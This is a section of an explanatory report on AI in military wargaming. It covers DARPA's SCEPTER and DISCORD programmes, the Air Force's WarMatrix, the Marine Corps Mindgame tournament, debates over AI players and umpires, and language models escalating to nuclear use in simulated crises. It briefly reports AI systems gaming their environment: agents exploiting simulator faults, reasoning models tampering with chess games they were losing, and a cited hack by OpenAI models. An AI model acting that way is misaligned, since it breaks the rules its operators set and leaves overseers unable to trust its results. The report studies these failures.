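SCEPTER, another DARPA program, looks for surprising courses of action. Detailed military simulators run too slowly for agents to fight millions of battles in them, so the agents search a simplified version. The best few plans then go to trusted, detailed simulators and to human reviewers. DARPA's *SCEPTER* gives a speed of 10,000 to 100,000 times real time, in scenarios with up to 10,000 agents. At the lower speed, a simulated day takes about nine seconds.

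In 2023, DARPA hired three organizations to try different ways of simplifying the search, as Breaking Defense reports:

- Charles River Analytics combines machine learning with experts' rules of thumb. A driver at a junction, for instance, considers turning left, turning right or going straight, and ignores all the angles in between.
- Parallax Advanced Research asks experts to draw flowcharts of events and possible responses, which software then explores. A retired Air Force master sergeant drafted one scenario with almost a thousand events.
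- BAE Systems runs an existing military simulator many times and uses the data to create a simpler, faster imitation of it.

The flowcharts exclude absurd plans, but also any plan that relies on an event the expert didn't draw. EURISKO's rivals had a similar problem when they designed their fleets around realistic assumptions.

In BAE's approach, experts have to judge which details of the trusted simulator are unimportant enough to leave out of the imitation. If they leave out one that matters, the agent may exploit its absence. Testing the agent's plan in the trusted simulator should reveal this, because that simulator still contains the detail. But the imitation inherits any errors in the trusted simulator, so a plan that exploits one of those errors will work in both.

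The check also misses good plans that look bad in the simplified version, because they never reach the trusted simulator. A team could estimate how often this happens by sending it a random sample of low-ranked plans along with the best ones.

In 2023 Kofford said the work was still at the "can this possibly work?" step. DARPA's program page describes the software as under development and gives no results from contests with human planners.

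#### DISCORD

In May 2026, DARPA invited proposals for DISCORD, a program that would use live sensor data and simulation to generate tactics during operations. DARPA's *DISCORD* gives a July 9 deadline and names no contractors. Intelligence Community News' *DARPA releases DISCORD solicitation* describes a 24-month program with two equal phases and several contractors. G2Xchange's *Disruption through Intelligent Strategies, Counter Options, and Resilient Defenses (DISCORD)* lists three technical areas: an "Asymmetric Advantage Engine," cooperation between people and machines, and experiments with live adaptation. Teams from the nonprofit research organizations IDA and MITRE will take part in the evaluation, according to Govly's *DARPA Solicitation for AI-Driven Tactical Decision Support (DISCORD Program)* (2026).

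DARPA wants the software to give commanders a range of strategies instead of a single best one, partly so that an enemy can't predict what the commanders will do. RAID likewise produced a range of ways to beat a hockey goalie.

Having varied plans can also protect against errors in the simulator. Suppose a commander has four plans, and each has a 50 percent chance of depending on something the simulator gets wrong. The chance that all four are flawed is about 6 percent if the errors are independent, but 50 percent if all four depend on the same doubtful assumption.

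The software therefore needs a good measure of how much two plans differ. RAID compared the type of shot and the position of the puck, which was simple and mostly worked. But two battle plans can use different routes and units and still both rely on the enemy's radar missing a low-flying aircraft. To protect against simulator errors, it would make more sense to compare the plans' assumptions than their movements.

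#### WarMatrix

In November 2025, the US Air Force asked companies for wargaming software that could run as many as 10,000 simulations for every decision. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants to Transform Its Wargames with AI* reports that the service also wanted AI agents to represent every entity in a game, suggest courses of action, and let players try out capabilities before anyone deploys them. The request therefore covers three of the four uses.

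The Air Force first used its new WarMatrix system in a two-week wargame that ended on March 27, 2026. More than 150 people took part and played more than six moves, each representing 24 hours. The U.S. Air Force's *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability* (2026) says that physics-based models helped determine the outcomes, while people remained central to planning and to judging the results. The game produced findings on future forces for the Secretary of the Air Force, but the announcement doesn't say what they were or whether AI agents discovered any of them.

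Running 10,000 simulations per decision would almost eliminate the effect of luck within the model, but it would not show what would have happened if the players had decided differently. Repeating a two-week game with 150 people even ten times would be very expensive, which is one reason planners are interested in AI players.

#### The Mindgame Tournament

The Marine Corps' Mindgame Tournament puts people against an AI opponent in the professional edition of *Command*. It runs from December 1, 2026 to April 1, 2027, so its final results are months away. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) reports that the company Strategy Robot developed the opponent and that the scenarios involve drone swarms and carrier strike groups. According to the Marine Corps, the AI uses computational game theory to generate plans instead of following a script,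 and it changes those plans as the game unfolds. Players can also discuss their decisions with a language model that has access to data from their games.

Even a lopsided result could have several explanations. The AI might win because it plans better, gives orders to a hundred drones faster than a person can, or has found a fault in *Command*. People might win by finding a weakness in the AI, as an expert did with KataGo after studying games it had lost, and a four-month tournament gives them time to look for one. The organizers could learn more by replaying the AI's best attacks with slightly different settings and having people try the same tactics against each other.

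A fault in *Command* could also have distorted earlier studies. Marine Corps Gazette's *Wargaming with Command Professional Edition* (2021) reports that the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory has used the software since January 2020 to help analyze force design, meaning what units and equipment the Corps should have.

### Do wargames need people?

Some specialists think AI players don't serve the purpose of wargaming. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) argue that it is a "category error" to treat a wargame as a search for the best response to an opponent. In their view, wargames exist to study how people make decisions under pressure, and the players' reasons matter as much as their moves, whereas games between language models produce information about the models.

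League and Dawson reply that people will increasingly make such decisions with AI advice, so researchers should study AI decision-makers too. The dispute is partly about what counts as a wargame, since both pairs of authors agree that games between AI players mainly teach us about AI.

For exploit-finding, it matters more whether an outcome depends on people. In the drone attack, physics determines how many interceptors the ship can fire in a minute, but its crew decides whether to fire them at drones. An agent can search the physical part thoroughly, but its result is only as reliable as the evidence about what crews do. The Navy could get that evidence by putting real crews in the simulated ship and running the drone attack against them.

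Panda and Reddie do think language models could usefully support a game by writing scenarios, helping players think through an enemy's replies, and looking for contradictions in a scenario before people play it. Looking for contradictions is a form of exploit-finding, and a model's mistakes would do little harm there because a designer can check each contradiction it reports.

Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, is more skeptical. She writes about matrix games, in which players propose actions and argue about what would happen, and an umpire usually decides. She doubts that language models will ever run such games as an expert does. She argues that human players hold grudges, forget things and think about survival, while a model optimizes for the best output and can draw on far more information than any policy expert. She also doubts that models would keep secrets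 or stay within the rules, citing OpenAI models' hack of the AI company Hugging Face.

Some reasoning models tampered with chess games they were losing, which supports the worry about rules. Some of the other differences are easier to reduce. For example, a researcher can withhold information from a model or tell it that its character distrusts a particular ally. Experiments in which people and models play the same scenario could test whether the model then behaves like a person.

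People in a wargame don't behave exactly like people in a crisis either. League and Dawson point out that games strongly encourage players to act, while real governments often wait. They think it is fairer to judge AI players against human players than against perfection. That standard is sensible for a practice opponent, but less reassuring when a government wants to predict what a particular foreign leader will do, because human players may also predict this badly.

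Cohen's doubts extend beyond language models. The crew in a physics-based simulation doesn't panic, get tired or misunderstand an order unless a programmer has included those effects. Without them, a search agent may find plans that depend on hundreds of people carrying out instructions perfectly.

### Where does AI escalation come from?

Language models have often escalated when researchers put them in charge of simulated countries. A policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI describes a simulation in which all five tested models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, sometimes as far as using nuclear weapons. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in nuclear crises. According to Panda and Reddie's summary, the models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the 21 games, and one side or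 the other made strategic nuclear threats in 76 percent. Newer models have since replaced all three.

Nobody has established why this happens. League and Dawson distinguish three explanations:

- Payne attributes escalation to the models themselves.
- Panda and Reddie attribute it to the texts the models learned from. Classic works on nuclear strategy analyze threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. There is much less writing on how to accept a defeat or end a limited nuclear war.
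- League and Dawson suspect the design of the games, especially the goals that players receive.

The evidence on training is also mixed. Panda and Reddie find it reasonable to suppose, as Payne does, that training on human ratings makes models more likely to escalate. But in the simulation Stanford HAI describes, the model that made the most escalatory decisions was the only one without such training. A comparison with only one such model can't settle the question, because that model may have differed from the others in many ways.

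Playing more games with the same model wouldn't help, because when an agent fights more battles in a faulty simulator, the average becomes very precise but stays wrong. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale.

League and Dawson's games differed from Payne's in at least two ways. The models described their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu, and at first they had no assigned goals. League and Dawson therefore propose a test that uses a single version of one model and a single scenario, varying whether the model chooses from a menu and whether it is assigned goals. They estimate that a few hundred games would be enough. With 300 games, split evenly, each comparison would have 150 on either side and a standard error of at most 6 percentage points, so an effect of 20 points would be easy to see.

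*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) uses this kind of design to study the effect of prompt language. Nine models advise a fictional country called Alpha, which is competing with Beta for a resource called oranium. At round 10, each model picks one action on a scale from 0 (doing nothing) to 10 (launching nuclear weapons). Every model gets the same history, and only the language of the prompt changes.

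The researchers chose a game because several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. All nine models took part when the researchers presented the question as a move in an academic game. A model's behavior in a wargame may therefore be a poor guide to the advice it would give in a real crisis.

A reinforcement learning agent in a physics-based simulation isn't trained on texts about nuclear strategy. It can still escalate, but the cause is easier to find. If its reward counts only enemy ships sunk, and nuclear weapons sink ships without any penalty, it will learn to use them. A planner can read the reward formula and add the missing penalty, although deciding how large it should be for a nuclear strike is not really a technical question.

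League and Dawson also found signs that models repeat history instead of responding to the game. In their Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of what had happened earlier in the game. They suggest starting with a scenario that matches the historical record, then changing it step by step until the model stops following the record. This test would be useful to anyone using a language model to look for unfamiliar tactics.

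### Who decides what happened?

In many wargames, an umpire has to decide whether an attack succeeded or how a government reacted. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, objects especially to language models in open-ended games, because a model's words can determine both what a player attempts and what then happens in the game. He names five failures:

- **Decision laundering**, as when officials present a plan they had already chosen as the finding of an AI wargame.
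- **Adjudication opacity**, as when nobody can tell why the model ruled that a blockade had failed.
- **Role collapse**, as when a model that is supposed to play a hostile general starts to reason like a helpful assistant.
- **Escalation through adjudication**, as when the umpire describes an ambiguous naval maneuver as an attack, and the players respond to the description.
- **Failure of strategic imagination**, as when the models consider only familiar options.

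Matlin argues that no wargame with language models should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case. A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. He thinks ordinary benchmarks can't provide one. Without a safety case, he would use these games only to stress-test AI agents that might influence decisions.

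Matlin's demand for a safety case seems right for choosing plans or weapons, where a false result does the most harm. It would be excessive for an engineer who uses a language model to look for faults in a simulator and checks each report. One objection to the demand is that wargames between people influence policy without a safety case, and that human umpires also make rulings they can't fully explain. But players can question a human umpire, and different umpires make different mistakes, while copies of one model are likely to repeat the same one.

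Most of these objections concern language models, but some apply equally to agents that search a physics-based simulation.

| Objection | Language-model players or umpires | Search in a physics-based simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Officials use the result to justify an earlier decision | Applies | Applies |
| The adversary's aims are unknown | Applies | Applies |
| Simulated people don't behave like real ones | Applies | Applies wherever human decisions affect the result |
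| Nobody can explain the umpire's rulings | Applies | Applies less, because engineers can trace the calculation |
| Players escalate for unknown reasons | Applies | Applies less, because planners can inspect the reward |
| Players repeat history or familiar ideas | Applies | Applies only to the options that designers included |
| Plans ignore physical limits | Often applies | Applies where the physics is wrong |

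Combining the two approaches removes some of these problems. *IFPV* (2026) notes that many language-model wargames pay too little attention to how weapons and units physically work, and it proposes checking generated plans in a detailed simulation. The simulator, not a language model, would then determine whether the missiles reach the ship. However, a planner that repeatedly revises its plans using the simulator's results can learn to exploit errors in the simulated physics, as a search agent does. Someone would also still have to specify the simulated enemy's goals.
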